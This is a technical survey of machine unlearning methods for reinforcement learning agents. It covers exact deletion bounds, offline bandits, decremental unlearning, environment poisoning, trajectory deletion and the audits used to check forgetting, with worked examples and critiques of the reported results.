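The 1/ρ in this lower bound comes from ruling out bad actions. If one user can hardly affect the output, the learner needs evidence from many users before it can drop an action. An action that earns Δ less than the best one takes about 1/(ρΔ) tries to rule out, and each try loses Δ in reward, so the total loss is about 1/ρ regardless of Δ. The proof uses an environment made of *S* separate choices among *A* actions, each worth up to *H*, which gives *HSA*/ρ.

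The table shows how much reward the agent loses with a smaller ρ in an environment the size of the column, with *S* = 5, *A* = 2, *H* = 10 and a million episodes. The maximum total reward is 10 million.

| ρ | Share of retraining cost, ρ√(ln *T*) | Regret due to noise, *H*²·⁵*S*²*A*/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 158,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 316,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.6 million |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 15.8 million |

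At ρ = 0.05, the noise term is as large as the ordinary learning term, so stability roughly doubles the bound. At ρ = 0.001, a rerun is very unlikely, but the bound exceeds the total available reward and so guarantees nothing. The upper bound on the noise term at ρ = 0.05 is 158 times the lower bound of 2,000, and this ratio grows with the number of states. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's description of their algorithm as nearly optimal is therefore generous for this term.

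The logarithmic factors make this worse. With a 5% chance of failure allowed, the planner ignores its data on an action in a given state and step until the noisy count reaches about 78,000 visits. If all five states are reachable at some step, trying both actions that often in each state takes about 780,000 of the million episodes. This threshold is there for the regret proof. The deletion guarantee holds for any planner that uses only the noisy totals, so an operator could use one with a lower threshold and still delete users exactly. But the noise in a count would still have a standard deviation of about 1,500 visits when a total combines 20 blocks. The paper has no experiments showing how such a learner performs.

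### Customers who responded to another policy

Suppose an online shop adjusts its recommendations after customer 500's visit and shows the adjusted recommendations to customer 501. Customer 500 later asks the shop to delete their data. If customer 500 had never visited, customer 501 might have seen other products and bought something else.

*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* models each user as a fixed tree of responses to every possible sequence of recommendations. Removing customer 500 doesn't change customer 501's tree, but it may change the path the shop takes through it. The paper also assumes that neither the arrival of users nor the timing of deletion requests depends on what the learner does. The assumption about deletion requests fails if a user asks for deletion because the recommendations became uncomfortably accurate.

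The construction's best feature is that coupling leaves the policies later customers saw unchanged whenever the old run is kept. Their recorded responses are still valid, so nobody has to guess how those customers would have responded to different policies.

For a rerun, the algorithm calls an "environment oracle", which returns each later customer's response to the new policy. A simulator can provide these responses, but a shop's log can't, because with two possible recommendations at each of ten steps, a customer's tree has 1,024 paths and the log records only one. The shop would have to bring back every later customer and ask them to shop again as if for the first time. So for a live system, the 0.19 is better read as the chance that the shop can't carry out the request as defined than as a share of computing time.

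The shop could run the remaining episodes with new customers instead. If the new customers come from the same population as the old ones, this would probably preserve the guarantee on average over customers, though not for the particular people who came. The shop would also have to discard the later customers' records, and the deletion would not be complete until enough new people had visited.

Whether the log is an acceptable substitute depends on what it records. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested this with simulated robots that learn by imitating people's corrections. The three users who took turns correcting a robot were scripts, so the researchers could rerun the whole deployment without one of them. They measured how much the robots' actions after each removal method differed from those in the rerun, as a multiple of the difference that random training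 noise alone produces.

When users corrected the robot by taking full control, replaying the other users' logged sessions in their original order was enough for exact deletion. On a delivery task, the result differed from the true rerun by 0.91 times the noise level. Mixing the same corrections together and training on them in one pass gave a difference of 1.30 times the noise level. That method did just as badly in a control experiment where no user's corrections depended on anyone else's, so the error came from losing the order, not from users influencing one another.

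The result changed when users only nudged the robot. A nudge moved the robot's action 30% of the way toward the user's choice, so 70% of each recorded correction was the robot's own action, which the removed user had helped to shape. The distance between replay's result and the true rerun was 1.50 times the noise level on the delivery task and 1.69 times on a robot arm. No other method Pathak and Krishna tried reached the goal. A shop's log is probably more like the nudged data, since a customer's choice often depends on what the shop showed them.

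Some online problems avoid this difficulty. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) studies learners that receive a complete loss function in each round. These functions are fixed in advance and give the loss of any model, including models the learner never used, so the record is enough for retraining. The paper's simplest method doesn't need retraining. Under suitable conditions, each later update shrinks the effect of a deleted round by a constant factor, and the learner adds just enough noise to hide what is left. This gives approximate unlearning, and older rounds need less noise. The effect of an agent's early episodes may not fade in this way, because those episodes can determine which parts of the environment it explores later.

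### Deleting records from an offline bandit

The difficulty also disappears when the log is fixed. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest such case. A bandit is a decision problem with one state, where each action, called an arm, gives an immediate random reward. The learner has a log of *N* records, each with an arm and its reward, and must pick one of *m* arms without any further trials. Its error is the best arm's average reward minus that of the arm it picks.

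Their learner is pessimistic because it can't explore. It scores each arm by its average recorded reward minus a penalty that grows as the number of records shrinks, and picks the arm with the highest score. They use the approximate (ε, δ) definition of unlearning from classifier research, and let the unlearning procedure use a stored summary but not the full log.

One way to delete *k* records of an arm is to subtract their rewards from the arm's total and recompute its score, which the researchers call rollback. This gives exactly the same result as retraining, at almost no cost. The alternative is to leave the score as it is and add Gaussian noise. If the arm had *N*₀ records before the deletion, the bounds on the error are, up to constants,

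$$\text{rollback: }\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Nm)}{N_0-k}}\qquad\qquad \text{noise: }\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Nm)}{N_0}}+\frac{k\gamma}{N_0}$$

with γ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. In both cases the bound can't fall below √(ln(*Nm*)/*N*⁎), where *N*⁎ is the guaranteed number of records for the best arm. The lower bound for any method is of order *e*^(−ε)/√(*N*₀ − *k*), so when ε is small and the best arm has enough records, rollback is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

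Adding noise can give lower error than rollback when privacy requirements are loose, because the score still uses the deleted records. The algorithm that Ye, Wang and colleagues propose adds noise if the records belong to the arm it had picked and γ is small, and otherwise rolls back. On simulated five-arm logs of at most 1,300 records, its error was 4% to 23% below that of rollback when the deletions came from the best arm. But these tests set γ to 0.5, which gives an ε of about 9.7 if δ is one in 100,000. That ε allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 16,000, so rollback is the better choice for someone who wants their records gone.

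Deleting the same number of records raises the rollback bound much more for an arm with few records. In a log of 3,000 records and five arms, deleting 75 records from an arm raises its bound from 0.127 to 0.135 if the arm has 600 records, and from 0.31 to 0.62 if it has 100.

Suppose the arm with 100 records has an average reward of 0.9 and a rival with 600 records has an average of 0.6. After the penalty, their scores are 0.68 and 0.51, so the learner picks the better arm. After the 75 deletions, the first arm's average may still be 0.9, but a larger penalty lowers its score to 0.46 and the learner switches to the rival.

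Ye, Wang and colleagues also consider logs in which a fixed policy chose arms at random, picking the best arm with probability at least 1/*C*⁎. For *C*⁎ of 2 or more, the rollback bound becomes √(*C*⁎ ln(*Nm*)/(*N* − 2*kC*⁎)), as long as the denominator is at least 1. If the best arm makes up a fifth of the log, 80 deletions can therefore lower the denominator as much as losing 800 records would. If it makes up well over half, the learner can pick the most common arm, and its error falls exponentially as the log grows.

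These results assume that the choice of records to delete doesn't depend on their rewards. That is doubtful for a shop, where dissatisfied customers may be more likely to ask for deletion, which would leave the remaining records too favorable.

### From small tables to neural policies

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's method needs too much memory even for the shop they use as an example, unless the shop sells very few products. With 100 products and a state defined by the customer's last two choices, there are 10,000 states. For ten-step visits, each block of the tree would need about 100 billion entries, most of them for transitions between states. Even the five-cell column needs about 1.5 billion noisy numbers for a million episodes, because the tree keeps every block. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open whether exact unlearning is possible with memory that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

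The guarantees don't cover neural policies. A network has no summary of its experience comparable to a table's counts, which contain everything the planner needs. Totals of the training gradients (the adjustments each episode makes to the weights) might serve instead. Ullah and Arora use noisy gradient totals for simpler models, and *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* extends the deletion technique to the kind of function neural networks have, but doesn't establish how accurate such a model would be. For a network with a million weights and a million episodes, the tree of totals would hold about two trillion numbers. Deep agents also train repeatedly on steps from a replay buffer, so one user's episode can enter thousands of updates, whereas the tree includes it only once.

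## Making an agent forget an environment

Exact deletion relies on tables of counts, which a neural policy doesn't have. Ye and colleagues instead change the network directly, without the guarantee in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*. Their two procedures aim to meet the performance-loss criterion. Decremental reinforcement learning reduces the agent's Q-values in the environment it has to forget, and environment poisoning retrains the agent on a falsified version of that environment.

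Both procedures need either the environment or stored steps labeled with the environment they came from. The operator therefore has to use the environment again after its owner has withdrawn permission. In Ye and colleagues' procedure, the operator deletes the environment afterwards.

### Decremental reinforcement learning

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the agent in the removed environment for a fixed number of moves and have it choose every action with equal probability. The trained policy would go straight to the target and miss most of the states.
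2. Store each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state.
3. Pick a set of states evenly from the retained environments and record the original network's Q-values there. Using every state would take too much computation.
4. Fine-tune the network to minimize the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{s\in S_u}\big[\|Q_{\pi'}(s)\|_\infty\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\notin S_u}\big[\|Q_{\pi'}(s)-Q_{\pi}(s)\|_\infty\big]$$

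The symbols have the same meanings as in the performance-loss criterion, and the double bars again denote the largest absolute value, here across the actions. The first term shrinks Q-values in the removed environment, and the second penalizes changes to Q-values elsewhere. If the original values in a retained state were 6, 3, 3 and 1, and the new ones are 5.5, 3, 3.2 and 1, the penalty is 0.5, the largest change.

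The loss as written doesn't use the recorded actions or rewards, so an implementation needs only the states. Fine-tuning took about a tenth of the samples that retraining used. The grid-world network is tiny, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and about 2,900 weights.

In Ye and colleagues' plots, both terms of the loss level off during training. Their proof that the first term must level off relies on rewards being bounded, but a bounded quantity can fluctuate forever.

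### Why smaller Q-values don't mean lower returns

Suppose the agent is in a state of the removed environment where it can move up, right, down or left. Only the value with the largest magnitude contributes to the first term, so training changes that value until it ties with the next largest, then changes both, and so on. The table shows this process for two sets of values, one from an environment with positive rewards and one where every step gives a negative reward. For simplicity, each value can change without affecting the others.

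| First term of the loss | Positive values (up, right, down, left) | Negative values (up, right, down, left) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, 5, 4, 2 | −2, −4, −5, −8 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 4, 2 | −2, −4, −5, −5 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4, 2 | −2, −4, −4, −4 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2, −2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In both columns, "up" starts as the best action. With positive values, it loses its lead as soon as the loss reaches 5. With negative values, training first raises the value of the worst action, and "up" stays clearly the best until the loss has fallen by three quarters, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action would behave as before for most of the process.

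In both cases, the agent ends up indifferent between actions. An agent that minimized its return would choose "left", but the loss never makes the agent prefer "left". In the three-by-three room from earlier, an indifferent agent takes 18 steps on average to leave, while one that minimizes its return never leaves. The final zeros are also wrong as estimates of the return, because the indifferent agent's true expected return in that room is −18. Training has changed the network's predictions, but the return falls only if the new predictions lead to worse actions.

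The meaning of the double bars is somewhat unclear because the paper's list of symbols defines them as "the maximum dimension in a vector". If this means the largest signed value, the negative values would all fall to −8 and then keep falling together without limit, so an implementation would need a lower bound. The paper also describes the network's four outputs as action probabilities, in which case the smallest possible maximum is 0.25, when all four actions are equally likely. Under every reading, the method flattens the agent's preferences and does not minimize return.

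A network rarely gives different actions exactly equal values. If training scales the values of four actions from 8, 5, 4 and 2 down to 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss falls by 90%, but an agent that takes the highest-valued action still chooses the same one. A low loss is therefore poor evidence of forgetting unless the agent also chooses at random among actions with close values.

### Environment poisoning

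Poisoning changes what happens after an action. In a grid, the operator might add a fake obstacle, remove a real one or move the target. A second learner, the poisoner, decides which changes to make. The poisoner's "state" is the agent's current policy, and its "action" is a change to the environment's transition rules. Each round goes as follows:

1. The poisoner usually picks the change with the highest estimated value, but with a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 it picks another at random.
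2. The operator applies this change on top of those from earlier rounds.
3. The agent trains in the altered environment with an ordinary algorithm such as deep Q-learning.
4. The operator scores the new policy and uses the score to update the poisoner.

After a set number of rounds, the agent's latest policy is the unlearned one. The score for round *i* is

$$R_i=\lambda_1\,\Delta\big(\pi_i(s_i)\,\|\,\pi'(s_i)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{s\notin S_u}\sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

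The first term measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between two policies. Ye and colleagues suggest using KL divergence for this, and it makes sense to compare the policies before and after the round. The second term adds up the agent's expected rewards on a sample of states from the retained environments. The two λs set the balance between the terms.

The first term rewards any change in the agent's policy, even if the agent performs just as well. In the three-by-three room, a fake obstacle in the center would make the agent follow the wall. The poisoner would score well because the policy would be very different, but the agent would still reach the exit in four steps. Moving the exit to another corner would do more damage if the agent relies on memory to find it.

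The second term also has a weakness, because *r*(*s*, *a*) is only the immediate reward. In the five-cell column, the only reward comes from stepping down out of cell 3. If poisoning elsewhere taught the agent to step up in cells 1 and 2, the term wouldn't change, even though an agent starting in cell 1 would never reach the reward. An implementation for environments like this one should score complete runs instead.

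Ye and colleagues update the poisoner with DDPG, an algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles. But the poisoner picks from a list of changes, so deep Q-learning would be the more natural choice. The poisoner also needs a representation of the agent's policy as input, and the raw weights would be about 2,900 numbers even for the small grid-world network.

### How much the agents lost

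The grid-world figures given earlier, 55.8 steps instead of 19.34 and a reward of −273.5 instead of −44, come from decremental unlearning. The longer walks explain only part of the drop in reward. At the original average penalty per step, 55.8 steps would have given a reward of about −127, so the average penalty also roughly doubled, probably because the agent hit more obstacles. Poisoning had a similar effect.

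In VirtualHome, the simulated household, and MazeExplorer, the three-dimensional maze, the agents used a convolutional network to process images. Both methods again made them slower and less successful. Ye and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that one household task took 10 seconds before unlearning and 1 minute 45 seconds afterwards. In aircraft landing, collisions tripled, as described earlier.

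The effect increased with grid size, from 5×5 to 15×15 cells. With decremental unlearning, it also increased as the number of obstacles in a 10×10 grid rose from 10 to 15, then leveled off at 20. The effect of poisoning varied less across these layouts and increased with more drastic changes to the transitions. Small random changes to the agent's action probabilities made little difference to either method.

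Poisoning took 20.17 seconds, 7% longer than decremental unlearning. To remove ten environments out of 100, decremental unlearning took 64.83 seconds, poisoning 73.56 and retraining 746.25. These times come from very small networks. Because poisoning trains the agent again in every round, its running time could grow much faster with an agent that takes days to train.

Ye and colleagues also tested the agents in five grids not used in training, and the agents still performed well. They conclude that unlearning erases only features specific to the removed environment. But an agent that fails in one grid and does well in 19 familiar grids and five new ones must be able to tell that grid from the others. Its network must therefore respond to something distinctive about the removed grid, which is hard to reconcile with having forgotten it. A retrained agent wouldn't need this ability because,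 as the earlier comparison showed, it also does well in the grid left out of its training.

### Which method does more damage elsewhere

Decremental unlearning is prone to over-unlearning because environments share states, or have similar ones, and the network uses the same weights for all of them. The new policy also starts out identical to the original, so the second term of the loss is zero and only the goal of lowering Q-values in the removed environment drives the first updates. The penalty in the second term takes effect only after those updates have done damage in other environments. A larger weight on this term would speed up the repair but couldn't prevent the initial damage.

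Ye and colleagues argue that poisoning avoids over-unlearning because the agent learns something new instead of losing what it knew. In the grid world, decremental unlearning visibly changed performance in retained environments 18 and 19, while poisoning left it almost unchanged. Results were more mixed in the recommendation test, which used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and took the user's rating of the recommended film as the agent's reward.

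| Measure | Before | Decremental | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the removed user | 92.07% | 68.63% | 64.41% |
| Reward from the removed user | 41.42 | 20.03 | 18.25 |
| Average accuracy for other users | 91.52% | 90.89% | 91.43% |
| Average reward from other users | 39.90 | 38.82 | 37.17 |

Poisoning preserved the other users' accuracy better but reduced their reward more, by 2.73 points compared with 1.08. The claim that it avoids over-unlearning therefore holds for accuracy but not for reward. The paper's conference slides describe poisoning as the more effective method, and it was slightly more effective for the removed user.

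They also say that poisoning cannot cause catastrophic forgetting, because it alters only the transitions, not the states, actions or rewards. This argument is weak because different transitions lead the agent to different states, which changes its training data. And if a poisoned grid looks like a retained one but works differently, the agent learns to respond to similar observations in conflicting ways. In the five-cell column, moving the reward was enough to start erasing the old route, although the cells looked the same.

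Ye and colleagues reject a simpler way to make an agent fail, which is to reverse its rewards in the removed environment so that *r* becomes −*r*. They say this would disrupt the reward structure that the agent's behavior depends on in every environment. In the three-by-three room, each step would give a reward of 1 instead of −1, and the agent would learn to stay as long as possible. Since the agent uses the same weights in every room, it might start to dawdle in the other 19 as well.

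The objection applies best to fine-tuning on the removed environment alone. The earlier baseline, which reversed the sign of the loss in that environment but trained normally elsewhere, avoided this damage. Reversing the loss pushes each Q-value further from its target, upward if it was too high and downward if it was too low, and nothing limits how far. Reversing the reward instead at least defines a proper task, but it produces an agent that fails on purpose, which carries the privacy risk described earlier.

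### Reconstructing the environment from behavior

The floor-plan scores given earlier come from an audit called environment inference, which Pan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019). They noticed that a trained agent followed the same path across a grid even after they had removed all the obstacles. The agent had apparently memorized the map, so its choices could reveal where the obstacles had been.

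Their attacker can query the policy but not see its weights, and knows the target's location, the rewards and some rules for plausible floor plans. For example, all the free cells must connect, and walls are one cell thick. The search uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate a set of random maps that obey the rules.
2. Train an agent on each map and count the states in which its action matches the target agent's. This count is the map's score.
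3. Carry the highest-scoring maps over to the next round.
4. To fill the remaining places, draw two maps at random and keep the better one as a parent, then choose a second parent in the same way. The new map takes a middle stretch of cells from one parent and the rest from the other.
5. Switch each cell of the new map between free and blocked with probability 0.05, and discard the map if it breaks the rules.
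6. Repeat, and return the map with the highest score.

Pan and colleagues tried this on 20 seven-by-seven floor plans and ran each search from eight random starts. On average, the search recovered 89.55% of the cells from agents trained with deep Q-learning and 95.83% from agents trained with policy gradients, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. It recovered more from the policy-gradient agents because the attacker could compare whole sets of probabilities instead of single choices. Generating maps at random and keeping the best one recovered 61.31% and 68.55%, respectively.

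Ye and colleagues used the same kind of search on a five-by-five grid. The reconstructed map was wrong in 12 of 25 cells before decremental unlearning and in 20 afterwards, which is the drop from about 50% to 20% correct mentioned earlier. They treat this drop as clear evidence of success, though they conceded in the earlier version of the paper that their inference strategy was "not particularly effective".

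These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do. If each cell is either free or blocked, coin flips would get about half of them right, so the search did no better than chance even before unlearning. The later score would be far below chance. Coin flips would miss 20 or more cells only about twice in a thousand tries, and an observer who knew the map was this wrong could switch every cell and get 20 right. If the cells have more than two possible values, chance is lower and the drop is easier to believe. Results for many grids would also help, since a single map can come out well or badly by luck.

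A failed reconstruction shows only that one time-limited search couldn't recover the right map from the agent's current actions. Information about the environment may still be in the network. For example, an operator could leave the weights unchanged and add a rule that replaces the agent's actions with random ones in the removed environment. The search would fail, but switching off the rule would restore the original agent.

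The search can also fail for reasons unrelated to forgetting. It compares the target agent with agents trained to do well on each candidate map, so it can fail on any agent that performs poorly in general. Pan and colleagues point out that several maps can also lead to the same policy, so the search may settle on the wrong one. They add that an agent able to plan in any environment would be almost impossible to attack this way, presumably because it would behave sensibly on every candidate map. An agent that generalizes well can therefore pass the audit without having unlearned anything.

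The audit would be more informative with a retrained agent as a control. If the search did equally badly on the unlearned agent and on one that had never entered the environment, that would be some evidence of forgetting. Pan and colleagues' other attack may suit this purpose better. They trained agents under several known conditions, recorded how each agent performed under all of them, and used these records to train a classifier to identify the condition an agent had trained under. The classifier picked the correct road surface out of five in a car-racing simulator 94.3% of the time, and the correct version of a hopping robot out of six 81.3% of the time. An auditor could train agents with and without the removed environment and check which group the unlearned agent resembles. This would also expose an agent that performs noticeably worse in the removed environment than agents that never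 trained there.

### Removing an observation instead of an environment

Yang and colleagues object to methods that alter states, rewards or transitions, because these change the environment when the aim is to change the policy. Their algorithm removes one component of the agent's observations and leaves the environment unchanged. It uses a Q-table and a set of trajectories from the original policy.

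Take an agent that sees which room it is in and whether a lamp is on. The lamp starts off, which makes "off" the default. Opening a door is worth 10 with the lamp on and 4 with it off. The step before costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. To remove the lamp from the agent's observations, the algorithm makes three passes over the trajectories:

1. **Q-Cover** finds each point where the lamp is on and overwrites the value there with the value for the same room with the lamp off. The 10 becomes 4.
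2. **Q-Backward Substitution** carries the change back to the start of the trajectory. The previous step was worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6.
3. **Q-Backward Optimization** goes through the same trajectories again and updates each value using the best action available at the next step. If another action at the earlier step is worth 5, the agent now prefers it.

The backward pass deals with the problem from the five-cell column, where the trace of an old experience had moved to a different cell. Resetting only the entries that involve the lamp would leave the 8 in place, and the agent would keep heading for the door because of a lamp it can no longer see.

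The default value may be a poor substitute, though. An agent that had never seen the lamp would learn an average over runs with the lamp on and runs with it off. If the lamp is usually on, that average is much closer to 10 than to 4, and the last pass may not correct the difference. This could be one reason, besides ties, that the agent's policy did not fully match the retrained policy in the cliff task.

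Yang and colleagues want the agent to act as well as it can without the deleted information, whereas Ye and colleagues would count a drop in performance as success. For Yang and colleagues, a drop matters only if the retrained policy doesn't share it. The full agreement in their three-by-three grid covers two versions of the task. In one, the agent could no longer see whether it had collected a token. In the other, they also removed the token's reward, so the right behavior was to walk straight to the exit. All the reported experiments use tables. A neural network has no separate entries to overwrite, so a deep version would have to control the side effects of each change.

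### Two owners with similar environments

One owner's deletion request can also harm another owner. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent whose training environments included two similar ones with different owners. One owner asks for deletion, while the other wants the agent to keep working in theirs. A malicious requester could harm a rival by submitting an environment that resembles the rival's and later withdrawing it.

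In a grid world, the agent earned an average reward of 53.55 in the second owner's environment before unlearning. The table shows its average reward there after it unlearned the first owner's environment.

| Method | Identical environments | Slightly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Decremental | 42.21 | 47.55 |
| Poisoning | 41.45 | 48.67 |

The second owner lost 21% to 23% of the reward when the environments were identical and 9% to 11% when they differed slightly. Average reward across the retained environments fell by less than 3%, so an operator who checked only the average could easily miss the harm.

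An operator who screens for duplicate environments has no good way to respond after finding one. Unlearning both environments directly harms the second owner, and rewards in that owner's environment fell to about 43. Removing the second owner's environment from the training data while unlearning the first had a similar result. Refusing the request protects the second owner but penalizes anyone whose building resembles another, as apartments in one block often do.

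The performance-loss criterion can't work for identical environments, whatever the algorithm, because an agent that can't tell two buildings apart can't do badly in one and well in the other. Retraining without the first owner's data avoids this contradiction because it doesn't require the agent to fail anywhere, and the second owner's reward stayed at 51.53. But the retrained agent also earned 52.05 in the first owner's environment, compared with 53.42 before. The first owner could take that as proof that the operator had ignored the request, and the operator would need training records to show otherwise.

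## Removing trajectories from an agent trained on a fixed dataset

Environment poisoning works only if the agent can act in the altered environment, so it can't be used on the hospital's treatment agent, which has only a log of old records. Gong and colleagues designed TrajDeleter for such agents. The operator supplies the trained agent and the dataset, split into a forget set *F* and a retain set *R*.

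### Editing the rewards

The operator can still edit the dataset. Gong and colleagues tested replacing every reward in the forget set with a random number between the lowest and highest rewards in the dataset, then training the agent further on the edited data. They also considered assigning the worst possible reward, but expected this to harm the agent's overall performance.

The five-cell column shows the difficulty. Suppose its log has ten runs, all of which step from cell 3 through the bottom exit for a reward of 1, and the operator has to delete one. With a small step size, Q(3, down) settles near the average reward for that step. Retraining on the other nine runs would give an average of 1, and the operator can match that only by leaving the deleted run's reward at 1. If the operator changes it to 0.5, the average is 0.95 and the agent still takes the bottom exit. If the operator changes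 it to −10, the average is −0.1 and the agent turns toward the top exit, which gives no reward, even though all nine retained runs earned 1 at the bottom exit.

### The two phases of TrajDeleter

TrajDeleter works with agents that have two networks: a policy network that chooses an action and a critic that estimates that action's Q-value. Robots usually need both because a joint can turn with any force in a range, so there is no short list of actions to compare.

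The forgetting phase changes the policy π′, which starts as a copy of the original π, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim R,\ a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim F,\ a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,a)\big]$$

The first term rewards good actions in retained states. The second rewards bad actions in the states of the forget set, and λ sets its weight. Gong and colleagues set λ to 1 and repeat these steps 8,000 times:

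1. Draw a batch of trajectories from each set.
2. For every step in them, compute the advantage of the recorded action, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take in that state.
3. Adjust the policy toward actions with a positive advantage in the retain set and away from them in the forget set.
4. Update the critic on the whole dataset with the original rewards, by a rule much like the Q-learning update.

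Suppose a state offers two actions worth 90 and 50, and the policy picks the better one nine times in ten. The average value is 86, so the advantages are +4 and −36. If the state belongs to the forget set, training shifts the policy toward the worse action. Once the policy picks that action nine times in ten, the average is 54. Decremental reinforcement learning would stop when the agent became indifferent between the two actions, but this objective continues to shift the policy until the agent always chooses the worse one.

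Setting λ = 1 also weights individual trajectories unequally when the sets differ in size, because each term is an average over its own set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, each of its trajectories gets 99 times the weight of a retained one. If both sets visit a state equally often relative to their size, the two terms cancel and the policy gets no training signal there.

The convergence phase repairs the damage with another 2,000 updates, which use only the retain set. It pulls the critic back toward the original one by minimizing

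$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim R}\Big[\big\|Q^{\pi'}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big\|_2\Big]$$

and adjusts the policy toward the actions that the restored critic rates highly.

Both phases still expose the agent to information from the deleted data. During the forgetting phase, the critic keeps training on the deleted trajectories and their true rewards. The convergence phase then copies the original critic, which also learned from them. In the hospital example, a deleted patient's outcome could still influence the estimates for similar patients. A critic trained without the deleted records would be better to copy, but training one would take most of the work of retraining the agent.

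Gong and colleagues also present a convergence theorem that bounds the distance to the best possible Q-function, assuming the dataset covers the states any policy would reach. Even if that assumption holds, the theorem doesn't guarantee forgetting, because it doesn't compare the unlearned agent with a retrained one.

### Auditing by predicted return

To measure forgetting, Gong and colleagues adapted *ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test for data piracy. It was designed to help the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody else's agent had trained on it. The auditor trains a critic and 15 shadow agents on the dataset, then records the actions that each shadow agent and the suspect agent choose in the states of one trajectory. The critic is used to predict the return of each action, which gives a series of predicted returns for each agent. The auditor then applies a statistical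 test for outliers. If the suspect's series is much further from the shadow agents' average than their own series are, the auditor concludes that the suspect did not train on the dataset.

The audit was right more than 95% of the time, but in these experiments the agents that hadn't trained on the audited dataset had trained on separately collected ones. An unlearning audit has to distinguish trajectories within one dataset, which is harder. When Du and colleagues split a dataset in half and tried older membership attacks on agents trained on each half, the attacks did no better than guessing.

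TrajAuditor, the version that Gong and colleagues built for unlearning, saves time by fine-tuning the shadow agents from the original agent. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune five copies of the original agent on the full dataset for 5,000 steps each. All of them have certainly trained on the forget set.
2. Take one trajectory and add a little random noise to its states, four times over. With five shadow agents, this gives 20 series of predicted returns.
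3. Compute the same series for the unlearned agent on the unaltered states.
4. Measure how far each series is from the shadow agents' average. If the unlearned agent's distance is an outlier, count the trajectory as forgotten.

They checked the audit on agents retrained from scratch without 1% to 15% of the data. When it classified a trajectory as training data, it was right 98.9% of the time, but it found only 80.3% of the trajectories the agents had trained on. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.87 to 0.88. Compared with training shadow agents from scratch, fine-tuning and added noise reduced the audit's running time by 97.8% and raised F1 by 0.08.

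The audit's errors make the unlearning method look more effective than it is. The audit misses about a fifth of the trajectories an agent trained on, so an agent that had forgotten nothing could appear to have forgotten about 20% of the forget set.

### Results on three simulated robots

The experiments used three tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which a robot has to move forward as fast as it can. Hopper has one leg, Walker2D has two, and Half-Cheetah is a two-dimensional model of a running animal. Each dataset has two million steps. Gong and colleagues trained agents with six offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, which is designed to underestimate the value of actions the data don't support. They then removed 1% or 5% of the trajectories. Each cell in the table gives the share of the forget set that TrajAuditor still detected, followed by the agent's average return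 in the simulator. We averaged these two numbers over the six algorithms and the two forget set sizes.

| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 3%, 3,276 | 1%, 5,834 | 2%, 3,702 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 74%, 3,402 | 49%, 5,850 | 60%, 3,509 |
| Random rewards | 52%, 3,464 | 28%, 5,770 | 33%, 2,449 |
| TrajDeleter | 7%, 3,405 | 0%, 6,050 | 9%, 3,745 |

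TrajDeleter removed 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5% of the target trajectories on the three tasks, as measured by this audit. The abstract gives the average as 94.8%, though these figures average 94.2%. Unlearning took a little over three minutes, about 1.5% of the more than three hours needed for retraining. Random rewards removed far less and reduced the return on Walker2D by a third.

Agents could still perform their tasks after TrajDeleter was applied. Gong and colleagues report that these agents' returns differed from those of retrained agents by 0.9% to 2.2%, but the averages in the table differ by 1% to 4%, with TrajDeleter's agents scoring higher on every task.

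The number of forgetting steps mattered most. On Hopper, the audit detected 78% of the target trajectories after 2,000 steps, 52% after 4,000 and 9% after 6,000. The weight λ made little difference with 8,000 steps. With 4,000 steps, raising λ from 0.25 to 1.5 increased forgetting but lowered the return on Walker2D from 3,923 to 3,238.

TrajDeleter failed with one algorithm, PLAS-P, on two of the three tasks, where the audit still detected 40% to 61% of the forget set. The cause may be the design of PLAS-P, which chooses actions through a network that has learned to reproduce the actions in the dataset. This would limit how far the forgetting phase can push the policy away from those actions. Gong and colleagues suggest instead that the audit may be at fault because it misses many training trajectories for PLAS-P agents. But missing trajectories would lower the detection rate, so this can't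 explain why the audit found so many.

They also ran the forgetting phase alone. Average returns were about 1,300 lower than with the full method on Hopper and 500 to 600 lower on Walker2D, but 100 to 300 higher on Half-Cheetah. The audit's results on the forget set changed by at most half a percentage point. The convergence phase therefore usually repairs performance, but it doesn't contribute to the forgetting that the audit measures.

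### Does the audit measure forgetting?

TrajAuditor uses the unlearned agent's own critic to predict returns in the states of the trajectory being audited. The forgetting phase makes the policy choose worse actions in those same states, so the predicted returns fall, their series becomes an outlier, and the audit counts the trajectory as forgotten. Using this audit to evaluate the method is therefore partly circular, because any large enough change in the predicted returns counts as forgetting, regardless of its cause.

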